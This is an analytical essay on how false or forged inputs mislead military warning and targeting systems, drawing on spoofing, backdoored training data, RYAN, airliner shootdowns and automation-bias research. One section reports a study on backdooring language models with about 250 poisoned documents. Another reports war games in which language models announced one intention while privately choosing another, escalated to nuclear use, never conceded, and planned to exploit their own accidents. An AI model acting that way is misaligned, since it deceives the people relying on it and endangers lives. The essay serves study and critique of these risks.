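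In June 2017 a ship's captain in the Black Sea found that his receiver placed the vessel at an airport more than 30 km inland. At least 20 ships nearby had the same problem. C4ADS, an American research group, later identified 9,883 suspected cases of spoofing (false position signals) in and around Russia, Crimea and Syria between 2016 and 2018, affecting 1,311 civilian ships. A captain at sea can easily tell that he is not at an airport, but an error of a few hundred metres would be harder to notice.

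In a targeting system, one false position can produce many others. If a drone's receiver places it 500 metres too far east, the software may record every vehicle the drone photographs as 500 metres too far east as well. Comparing the images with a map would probably reveal the error over a town, but might not over open desert.

Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to imitate, and many drones and missiles carry motion sensors that can reveal a sudden jump in position. In July 2025 the European Union's Galileo system began a civilian service that digitally signs its navigation data, so that a suitable receiver can reject forged data. The signatures are less effective against someone who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them.

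Ship positions are even easier to fake. Large ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. The system does not check whether the identity or position is true.

In June 2021, websites that collect AIS data showed a British destroyer, HMS Defender, and a Dutch frigate sailing to within about two nautical miles of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. USNI News reported that live webcams showed both ships still in port in Odesa, about 300 km away. Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst who tracks shipping, then found false tracks for nearly 100 warships from the previous year. He checked some of them against satellite images, which showed empty water where the tracks placed a warship. Four days after the false track, Defender did sail close to Crimea, and Russia said it had fired warning shots. A program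 that trusted AIS would have reported both the false approach and the real one.

The reports did not establish who made the false tracks or whether any navy acted on them. Warships have radar and do not depend on AIS to find one another. The risk is greater for software that monitors whole oceans, because radar and cameras cover only part of the sea at any moment and AIS fills the gaps.

### Corrupted training data

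An attacker can also corrupt the examples a program learns from. Mislabeling many images can lower the program's overall accuracy, which ordinary testing will often reveal. A backdoor is harder to find because the program makes a particular mistake only when it encounters a certain mark or phrase. The attacker creates the backdoor by adding a few examples that teach the program to make that mistake.

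In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 corrupted training documents were enough to put a backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models had learned from far more clean text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the experiment did not involve image recognition. But it does show that developers can't assume a few bad examples will have no effect in a huge training set.

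Ordinary accuracy tests are weak protection against backdoors. Suppose a trigger appears in one in 100,000 images, and developers test the program on 20,000 images chosen at random. There is about an 82 per cent chance that none of the test images contains the trigger, in which case the backdoor will not affect the test score.

Developers can reduce the risk by recording where each training example came from, limiting who can change the dataset, and having different people relabel a sample. This is harder when they start from a foundation model that another organisation trained on internet material. In 2019, Harvard's Belfer Center listed the military among the five areas most immediately exposed to attacks on AI, and argued that such attacks require organisations to change how they collect, store and use data.

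### Signatures and watermarks

Provenance is a verifiable record of where an image came from and how people have altered it. A satellite company can create one by computing a short digital fingerprint of the file and signing it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone changes even one pixel, the file no longer matches the signed fingerprint.

A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene was genuine or that the caption is true. As with launch notices, a missing signature means little unless genuine images usually carry one, and most genuine images do not. If 5 per cent of them do and forgeries never do, a missing signature multiplies the odds of forgery by only about 1.05. If a company signs 99 per cent of its images, a missing signature on an image supposedly from that company multiplies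 the odds by 100. Signatures are therefore most useful for images that a military gets from its regular suppliers.

Digital signing works less well on social media, where signatures often disappear when users take screenshots or platforms process files. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight platforms. Only one gave users any sign that the video was not real.

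A watermark instead marks images as artificial. Google's SynthID hides a pattern in the pixels that its software can detect. AFP found a watermark in the fake image of the bombed aircraft outline, so the method can work on a forgery that has already spread. But it only detects images from companies that add watermarks, so it would miss a crater pasted onto a satellite image by hand.

Google defended its Google Earth feature by saying that every image would carry SynthID and that anyone in doubt could check. Korda writes that researchers quickly disproved this, and he doubts that a casual reader would bother to check. Military software could check every incoming image automatically, which would solve the second problem but not the first.

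### Forgery detectors

Other programs look for traces that image generators leave behind. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) compared two types of neural network on about 134,000 real and generated satellite images. Convolutional networks, which examine an image in small patches, were good at finding local flaws. Vision transformers, which compare distant parts of an image, were better at finding large inconsistencies such as unnatural changes in terrain.

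Detectors can score very well when they have already seen images from the same generator. *TerraDiT* (2026), which describes a program for producing artificial satellite images, trained small detectors to measure how realistic various generators' images were. Detectors trained and tested on images from SDXL, an openly available generator, had F1 scores between 92.9 and 98.9. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a detector both finds most of the fakes and rarely mislabels real images. Training on the same generator's images is a large advantage, and an analyst usually doesn't know which generator a forger has used.

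*AI-GenBench* (2025), a set of tests based on 36 generators, calls images from unfamiliar generators the "real challenge" for detectors. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) notes that some studies report accuracy above 95 per cent, but proposes harder tests using images of unknown origin that have been degraded in unknown ways. Newer generators also need new tests, such as *DailyBench* (2026), which includes images from Nano Banana 2, the model behind Google Earth's withdrawn feature.

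These general tests may not predict how well a detector works on satellite images. *AI-GenBench* leaves out low-resolution and noisy pictures, and *DailyBench* discards fakes that score poorly for visual appeal. A forged picture of a missile base doesn't need visual appeal, and a little blur may make it look more authentic.

Many forgeries are also mostly real. The forger of the Tehran Times image started with a genuine satellite picture, so a detector trained on wholly artificial images might have missed the forgery. A more useful program would mark the altered area. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, found few suitable images for testing such programs. They built a prototype collection of 30 authentic images and 30 altered ones, some with pasted objects and others with areas filled in by AI. The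 collection is a useful start, but a detector that caught all 30 forgeries could still miss almost 10 per cent of similar ones.

As with missile warnings, most alarms will be false if forgeries are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of forgeries and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine images. Its F1 score would be 95 on a test with equal numbers of each. But if one in 1,000 images reaching a military analyst is forged, only about 2 per cent of the flagged images will be forgeries. A flag would therefore be a reason to look for another image, but not to discard the flagged one.

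### Comparison with other images

Looking for another image of the same place was the check that worked most clearly in 2026, and it didn't require knowing which program the forger had used. After an attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger, pictures appeared online that supposedly showed the main civilian terminal on fire. Vantor told AFP that its own satellite images helped confirm the pictures were fake. In the Tehran Times case, researchers exposed the forgery by finding the original image.

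The comparison image has to come from a separate source and the right time. An older picture can reveal that someone copied it, but it can't show whether a building burned down yesterday, so the restrictions on Middle East imagery hindered this check. Radar satellites can help when cloud or smoke hides the site, although their images may not show light damage.

A second image is less useful against a decoy, because the decoy is a real object that every camera will show. Radar or a heat sensor may reveal that a launcher has no engine or is made of wood, but the builders can add metal reflectors and heaters. Watching the object for several days may work better, since a launcher that never moves or receives supplies is probably not real. A commander trying to hit a mobile launcher may not have that much time.

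Forgeries can also lead people to reject genuine evidence. Korda gives the example of a government that has bombed a school and produces a forged image of suspicious tunnels beneath it. Weiner describes a similar danger for intelligence analysts, who may have good data but assume the enemy has faked it. Analysts who raise their standard of proof to keep out forgeries will also reject more true reports, including some that would have corrected an error.

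## How political conditions change what the same data mean

A flash over a missile field produces the same satellite data on a quiet day as during a standoff between nuclear powers. An attack is more likely during the standoff, so the same alarm is more likely to be correct. Bayes' rule accounts for this difference through the prior probability of an attack.

The table keeps the imaginary sensor from the earlier example, which gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 peaceful hours, and changes only the prior:

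| Chance of an attack in a given hour | Equivalent to one attack every | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 years | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11 years | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 months | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 weeks | 91% |

A system that keeps using the first row during a severe crisis will report a 1 per cent chance of attack when the right figure is 91 per cent. It will make the opposite error if officials wrongly believe they are in such a crisis. The sensor works equally well in both cases, so testing the sensor would not expose either mistake.

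Officials can check a prior by working out what it implies over a longer period. A chance of 1 in 1,000 each hour adds up to a 51 per cent chance of attack within 30 days, so an official who thinks war this month is unlikely should not use the last row. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. If a crisis of that length carried a 1 per cent chance of attack overall, the hourly chance would be about 1 in 31,000, and an alarm would be about 24 per cent likely to be real.

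The political judgement matters less when a second, independent sensor of the same quality agrees with the first. If both raise an alarm, the chance of a real attack is 99 per cent in the first row and over 99.99 per cent in the last. If the second sensor detects nothing, the chance falls to about 0.01 per cent in the first row but only to 9 per cent in the last, so leaders in a severe crisis could have good evidence against an attack and still be unable to rule it out.

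Software that combines sensor data with a political estimate should show that estimate and each sensor's result separately. Otherwise an officer won't know that a combined figure of 91 per cent is so high only because somebody raised the political estimate last week. The estimate must also exclude the reading being assessed. If a strange reading leads officials to raise the alert level, and the software treats the higher alert level as a further sign of danger, it has counted the reading twice.

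### When a familiar movement means something new

Some changes alter what data mean without altering how the data look. Machine-learning specialists call this concept drift, as distinct from the distribution shift that snow or new buildings cause. Satellite software may correctly report that a missile brigade left its garrison in both March and April, although it left for an exercise in March and to prepare for war in April.

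Suppose a brigade leaves its garrison in 90 per cent of the weeks before an attack. During the exercise season it leaves in half of peaceful weeks, so its departure is only 1.8 times as likely before an attack as in peacetime. Outside that season it leaves in 2 per cent of peaceful weeks, so its departure is 45 times as likely before an attack. A program that uses the same ratio all year will raise too many alarms in the exercise season, too few outside it, or both.

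Retraining the program on newer pictures doesn't solve this, because the program already identifies the vehicles correctly. It would need information about the exercise calendar, the state of negotiations, and whether the troops had brought blood supplies and field hospitals. Silence on a radio network is just as ambiguous. An army may stop transmitting because it is hiding an advance, practising hiding one, or sending its messages over buried cables instead.

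Russia massed troops near Ukraine in spring 2021 and then announced a withdrawal. It massed them again that winter, described some of the movements as exercises, and invaded in February 2022. Software that had learned from the first build-up to expect a peaceful end would have been wrong about the second. An opponent can also create this expectation deliberately. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked across it in October 1973, under cover of another exercise.

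### The Soviet attempt to calculate the danger

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union tried to build a warning system based on political and economic context. The programme, RYAN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), used a computer model of the balance of power between the superpowers and a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing to strike. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* describes it as the biggest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history.

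The fullest public account of the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviewed American intelligence for the White House. The government declassified most of it in 2015. According to the board, the KGB, the Soviet security service, began running the model in 1979. The model had 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly chosen from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees fed it new data, and the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, reportedly received results once a month.

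The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45, close to the critical threshold of 40. Below that level, the KGB and the military would have told the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

The score could have measured Soviet weakness accurately and still misled the KGB, which treated it as a sign of American intentions, on the theory that a much stronger United States might be tempted to attack. The weakness may have been real, since American simulations similar to the Soviet model suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their plans required. But a poor year for the Soviet economy could lower the score even if American plans had not changed. The designers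 also could not test whether 40 was the right threshold, since they had no past nuclear attacks to compare it with.

The Advisory Board found no evidence that the Politburo had tied the model to any war plan, and could not establish how much the model influenced the leaders. The Board suspected that the numbers appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers.

### How demands for reports shaped the reports

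On KGB orders, officers abroad watched the American president's airborne headquarters, the civil defence agency, and the movement of money and gold on Wall Street. They were also told to follow sales of fine jewellery and rare paintings, presumably because rich people who expected a war might move their wealth. The KGB ordered its London station to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. A KGB catalogue from 1984 or 1985 lists 292 indicators, including activity in the White House parking lot, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

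With 292 indicators, false positives are inevitable. If each has a 5 per cent chance of looking suspicious in an ordinary month, about 15 will do so on average. The indicators are also not independent. One large exercise could keep lights on in several ministries, fill their car parks and put aircraft on alert, and an analyst who counted these signs separately would treat one event as several.

In August 1984 a KGB general, Shapkin, visited East Berlin to discuss RYAN with East Germany's foreign intelligence service. Wolf (1984), *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, which the service's head sent to his superiors, records Shapkin's warning against being deceived by a large number of indicators. Shapkin also warned that a surprise attack might not set off all the signs on the list, because about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness.

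Moscow's demands also affected what its officers reported. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, whether or not they had learned anything. The Advisory Board writes that none of the political officers working on RYAN in London believed an attack was imminent, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They also thought their own station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy the demand. The board describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which the leaders' worry led to more reports, which made them more worried.

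The effect can be large. Suppose an embassy under no pressure would send an alarming report in 80 per cent of the fortnights before an attack and in 20 per cent of other fortnights. Each report is four times as likely before an attack as at other times, so ten independent reports multiply the odds of an attack by about a million. If pressure from headquarters raises those figures to 90 and 80 per cent, ten alarming reports should multiply the odds by only about three. Analysts who did not allow for the pressure could raise their estimate from one chance in a million to about even odds, even though the reports contained almost no information.

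The KGB later took some precautions. Wolf notes that officers in the field would receive broader instructions based on the list of indicators rather than the list itself, partly for secrecy and partly to keep them from sending back stock phrases. This might have made the reports more honest, but officers still had to report regularly.

Some misleading data came from the United States. The FBI told the Advisory Board that in some double-agent operations, American agencies had given the Soviets material that could suggest plans for a first strike. The agencies were presumably trying to make their agents credible or mislead Soviet planners, but they could not control how someone looking for evidence of an attack would interpret the material.

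### The dispute over Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. That year's exercise used new communication procedures and a scenario in which forces moved step by step from normal readiness to general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Soviet planners had reason to find this ambiguous, because their own war games always showed NATO launching a surprise attack under cover of a large exercise.

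The Soviet reaction was unusual. The Advisory Board reports that Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, air units suspended nearly all other flights, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told KGB stations in western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases. The Soviet alert apparently ended by 11 November.

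American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and treated their statements to the contrary as propaganda. The board disagreed and had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but it found the depth of their concern hard to gauge. American intelligence had seen no large-scale mobilisation.

Historians still argue over RYAN's part in this. *From the CIA's "A Cold War Conundrum" by Benjamin Fisher* (2014), on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, says the programme contributed to the risk of nuclear war through miscalculation. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, argues that RYAN was not operational during Able Archer and so could hardly have reported an attack. He concludes that there was no nuclear crisis.

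The East German notes support part of his argument. The KGB created its central RYAN division only in July 1984, eight months after the exercise, and Shapkin still called its structure tentative a month later. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Project RYaN* includes a list of indicators dated November 1984. But according to the same archive, the worldwide monitoring began in 1981, and the London station had standing orders by early 1983. RYAN therefore seems to have been collecting reports in November 1983 without a finished system for assessing them.

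His conclusion that there was no crisis is harder to defend, because the Soviet armed forces could have been alarmed without RYAN. The Advisory Board dates their first preparations to 20 October and the suspension of flights to 4 November, both before Moscow sent its telegram to the KGB stations. Over the preceding years, RYAN's reports may have made Soviet leaders more fearful, but the evidence doesn't show that the reports triggered the alert. The board's case is also incomplete, as it relied partly on a KGB defector, Oleg Gordievsky, and the government still withholds parts of the section on Soviet military moves.

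The board mainly criticised the American agencies for settling on one explanation. It wanted analysts to give each plausible explanation a rough probability and an estimate of the harm if they wrongly rejected it. An agency could then think that Soviet fear was probably propaganda and still advise against a provocative exercise, because wrongly dismissing that fear would do so much harm.

### Two airliners mistaken for attackers

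On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew knew that an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on another American ship the year before. Intelligence reports had also warned that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left.

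The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracking with weapons control, tracked the airliner correctly. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the system's tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But one operator reported a military code associated with F-14s. The investigators thought he had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it could pick up a military aircraft on the ground. Other crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Shortly before the captain fired, they gave its height as 7,800 feet, when it was at about 12,000 feet and climbing.

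Fogarty's report called this unconscious fitting of evidence to the crew's expectations "scenario fulfillment." The main displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive height readings during a gun battle, and the captain had less than four minutes to decide. The commander of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, was following the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

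Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. A Revolutionary Guard air defence unit, on alert for American retaliation, shot it down within minutes, killing all 176 people on board. A Guard commander said the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

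In this case the machine's output was apparently wrong too. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had moved the missile launcher and failed to realign it, so its radar displayed directions off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner flying away from Tehran seemed to be approaching the city. The operator tried to contact the command centre, but his message did not get through, and he fired without permission. The display gave the wrong direction, but the operator himself identified the object as a cruise missile.

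Much of this account comes from the government whose forces fired the missiles. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that Iran had planned the attack, but blamed the recklessness and incompetence of Iranian authorities. In 2021, an Ontario judge ruled in a case that Iran did not contest that the missile launches were intentional.

In both cases the crews had good reason to think an attack was more likely than usual, but both airports were still open to civilian flights. Suppose an air defence crew is certain that one cruise missile and 20 airliners will cross its radar during the night. Before the crew considers speed, height or direction, any given object is 20 times as likely to be an airliner as a missile. Software could display the number of scheduled flights beside the threat level, and check whether aircraft leaving a known runway appear where they should. The runway check would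 reveal a misalignment of 100 degrees at the first departure.

### How automated alerts could feed each other

When one country raises its alert level, its opponent's sensors may correctly detect the change. If the opponent's software treats this as a sign of attack and recommends a higher alert, and the opponent follows that recommendation, the first country's sensors will detect the change too. Each system then has accurate data about a real danger that its own side helped to create. This scenario is hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that two automated warning systems have ever driven each other towards war. Horowitz and colleagues write that there is no known case of an accidental war, although accidents have often raised tensions.

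Whether such an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose one country raises its alert level by 10 points, and each side then responds with half the other's last increase. The increases shrink to 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points, and the exchange fades. If each side instead responds with 20 per cent more than the other's last increase, the sixth response is about 30 points. Officials who take six hours over each response would take a day and a half to reach that point, which gives them time to notice the pattern. Systems that respond every minute would reach it in six minutes.

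Something similar happened in commerce in 2011, when two booksellers' programs set prices for the same biology textbook on Amazon based on each other's prices. One set its price slightly below the other's, while the second set its price about 27 per cent above the first's, and the price rose to over $23 million before a person intervened. Neither program had malfunctioned. The comparison has limits, because armed forces do not normally let software set alert levels, and commanders have far more reason than booksellers to monitor the result.

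Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, argues that the main risk may be the temptation to act with certainty when a situation calls for caution. He also worries that third parties could start the exchange by using forged news to exaggerate a threat.

Able Archer gives some idea of how people can stop such a cycle. The American officers in charge of the exercise saw signs that parts of the Soviet forces had moved to an unusual level of alert, but did not raise the alert level of their own forces. The Advisory Board thinks they were right but says they acted on instinct, because they had no guidance on what the signs might mean. Software programmed to match every increase would have raised the American alert level too.

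A warning system should therefore record its own side's movements. The board found that American officials often could not match secret US military activity with Soviet moves that might have been a response to it. Software with both records could at least show, for example, that an opponent's bombers went on alert two hours after an exercise began. Analysts could then consider whether the alert was defensive, though the timing alone would not prove it.

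### Whether language models could supply context

A language model can read speeches, news reports and exercise notices in many languages, so it could in principle estimate how tense a situation is and give a warning system the likely meaning of a troop movement. Nobody has published a test of this on real nuclear warnings. The closest public evidence comes from war games in which language models play national leaders.

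*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early set of simulations. Five models were tested, one at a time, with each controlling eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days. All five showed some tendency to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are now old, and the results are mainly of historical interest.

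*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games between newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both players moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did.

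At least one player crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. That figure may overstate how often players used them, because Payne counts every choice at or above that level, and some of the higher options are only threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once by a model's choice and twice by a simulated accident. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

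For a warning system, the most important result is that the models behaved very differently depending on how the crisis was framed. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of Payne's games without a deadline and in all of those with one. The deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a model this sensitive to how a crisis is described might also give very different estimates of danger from two briefings on the same facts.

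The choice of model also mattered. In a scenario about defending an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals such as alerts. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game. Governments using different models could therefore get very different readings of the same crisis.

Payne also tested how the models responded to accidents. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player was told it was unintended. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of the games. The opponent saw only the action, much as Pakistan saw only a missile when India launched one by mistake in 2022. Some models identified that their own accidents made them look reckless and planned to exploit this.

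The models often predicted their opponents' moves fairly well, but their predictions are hard to score. In one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a "final nuclear warning", which the game's accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war. Payne treats Gemini's prediction as a catastrophic misjudgement, but it was close to what GPT-5.2 intended, and no study of intentions could have revealed the accident.

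These games differ from real decisions because the models were playing to win and no real people would die if they chose badly. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Human players can also be more aggressive in a game than they would be in office. Payne had no human players for comparison, though he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China scenario. With only 21 games, a few unusual ones could also change the percentages considerably.

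Playing a leader also differs from advising one. A model that escalates when told to win might still judge accurately whether a troop movement was an exercise. To test that, researchers could give models the evidence available before past military build-ups, ask for the chance of an attack, and compare the answers with what happened. They would need cases too recent for the models to have read about the outcome. They could also reword each briefing without changing its facts, to see whether the estimate stayed the same. The cases could not include real nuclear attacks, so even good results would leave the most important estimate, the chance of a nuclear attack, untested.

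## Whether human review catches false inputs in time

To correct a false input, a person needs enough time, information from outside the machine, the authority to reject the machine's answer, and some knowledge of how the machine fails. Official promises of human control usually guarantee only the authority. Petrov had all four to some degree in 1983. The people who reviewed the Minab school as a target could have removed it from the list, but they apparently all relied on the same outdated record.

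### How much time a missile attack leaves

The table gives times for an attack on the United States, in minutes after launch. It assumes a 30-minute flight for a land-based missile and a 12-minute flight for one from a submarine off the coast. It allows four minutes for officers to assess the sensor data and reach the president, and seven for a launch order to reach the crews and for their missiles to get clear. These are round, unofficial figures for illustration.

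| Event | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite detects the exhaust | 1 | 1 |
| A radar detects the missile | 12 | 4 |
| The president hears an assessment based on both sensors | 16 | 8 |
| Last moment to order a launch before the warhead lands | 23 | 5 |
| The warhead lands | 30 | 12 |

The president would have seven minutes to decide in the first case, but in the second the assessment would arrive three minutes too late. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen. A president would spend some of that time hearing the options, and so could do little to check the data.

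Acting on the satellite alone would leave 18 minutes in the first case and none in the second. Waiting for radar uses up 11 of the 18 minutes, so leaders may be tempted to act without it. The first false alarm of June 1980 lasted 33 minutes, longer than a missile's whole flight.

The deadline applies only if leaders want to launch land-based missiles before an attack can destroy them. An American president could instead wait for explosions and then retaliate from submarines at sea, which would probably survive the attack.

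Targeting rarely has such a fixed deadline, but commanders can create one. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant in Gaza. If that figure is right, an officer could have read a name and a score but could hardly have checked the evidence behind them. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, however, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think early reports that officers had only seconds were probably wrong, and they attribute the controversial results to the level of confidence commanders accepted.

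### What experiments show about automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can make people act on a false alarm, or overlook a danger because no alarm has sounded. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to classify pictures of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

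People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. The participants also did little better than guessing, which gave them little reason to reject advice. In five practice rounds without a time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, when guessing would give 2.5.

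In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They report that in the easier rounds, where people could check the picture against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, cadets in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent.

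The first pair of figures probably makes automation bias look rarer than it was. The totals, 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for civilians, are about what one would expect from all the easier rounds with AI advice, although the article describes them as only the trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. The article's statistical model, which uses only rounds with wrong advice, gives rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The figures for rejecting correct advice are doubtful for the same reason. If about half the advice was correct, they imply that people rejected nearly 90 per cent of it, which is plausible only if the count includes people who had already given the right answer.

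The cadets did better than the civilians even after the model adjusted for the cadets' higher practice scores. Their military training may explain this, but the experiment did not test that explanation. The civilians also took the test three years earlier, and most came from other countries. The test couldn't measure how often people miss a danger when the machine gives no warning.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, although the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible if the tests resembled the conditions in which it is used.

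People may become less careful when a system has worked reliably for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Operators could therefore find it harder to question a warning system that gives a serious false alarm once in ten years than one that fails every week.

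People also defer much more when they can't check the evidence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played a simulated drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each one as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which kind it was. A humanoid robot, which had told them it could make mistakes, then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random.

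When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, close to chance. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent, so they kept a little of their own judgement. Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate a real military procedure, but an officer who sees a computer's verdict and not the sensor data is in a similar position.

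All these participants answered before they received advice, whereas a warning crew usually sees the computer's conclusion first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment in which 150 people judged criminal defendants with the help of an AI system that made mistakes. Those who saw its assessment before judging for themselves were less accurate. Target reviewers could record what they think a building is before seeing its label, although this would take longer.

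Experience doesn't remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. Unlike the people in the drone game, the radiologists could see the image the whole time.

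### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system whose computer tracks and classifies objects and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe both cases as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and units were used to leaving the system on its automatic settings.

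On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew. According to the British defence ministry's 2004 inquiry, the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's radio challenge with a friendly code, had probably lost power.

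The Patriot crew were free to hold their fire, but they had about a minute to decide. Their main communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they couldn't compare their track with the wider air picture. The inquiry also found that their training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because nearby Patriot radars were interfering with one another. After the first accident the Army had restricted automatic firing by keeping launchers on standby. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, and because the system was still in automatic mode, it fired. The officers had a chance to review the alarm, but they apparently didn't realise that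 the order would let the system fire without further approval.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions, while Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. If the computer had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have added about four false targets to the nine real ones. The board also found that crews had learned to trust the software and that the system was too automatic for such crowded skies.

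### How crisis rules weaken the checks

In a crisis or war, the commander of an American regional warning station may drop the second of the two actions that normally guard against an accidental missile report. The 2011 instructions that Hayes analyzes don't require approval from higher up. The two-action rule covers regional warning messages, not nuclear launches, and Hayes stresses that it differs from the two-person rule, which requires two people to agree.

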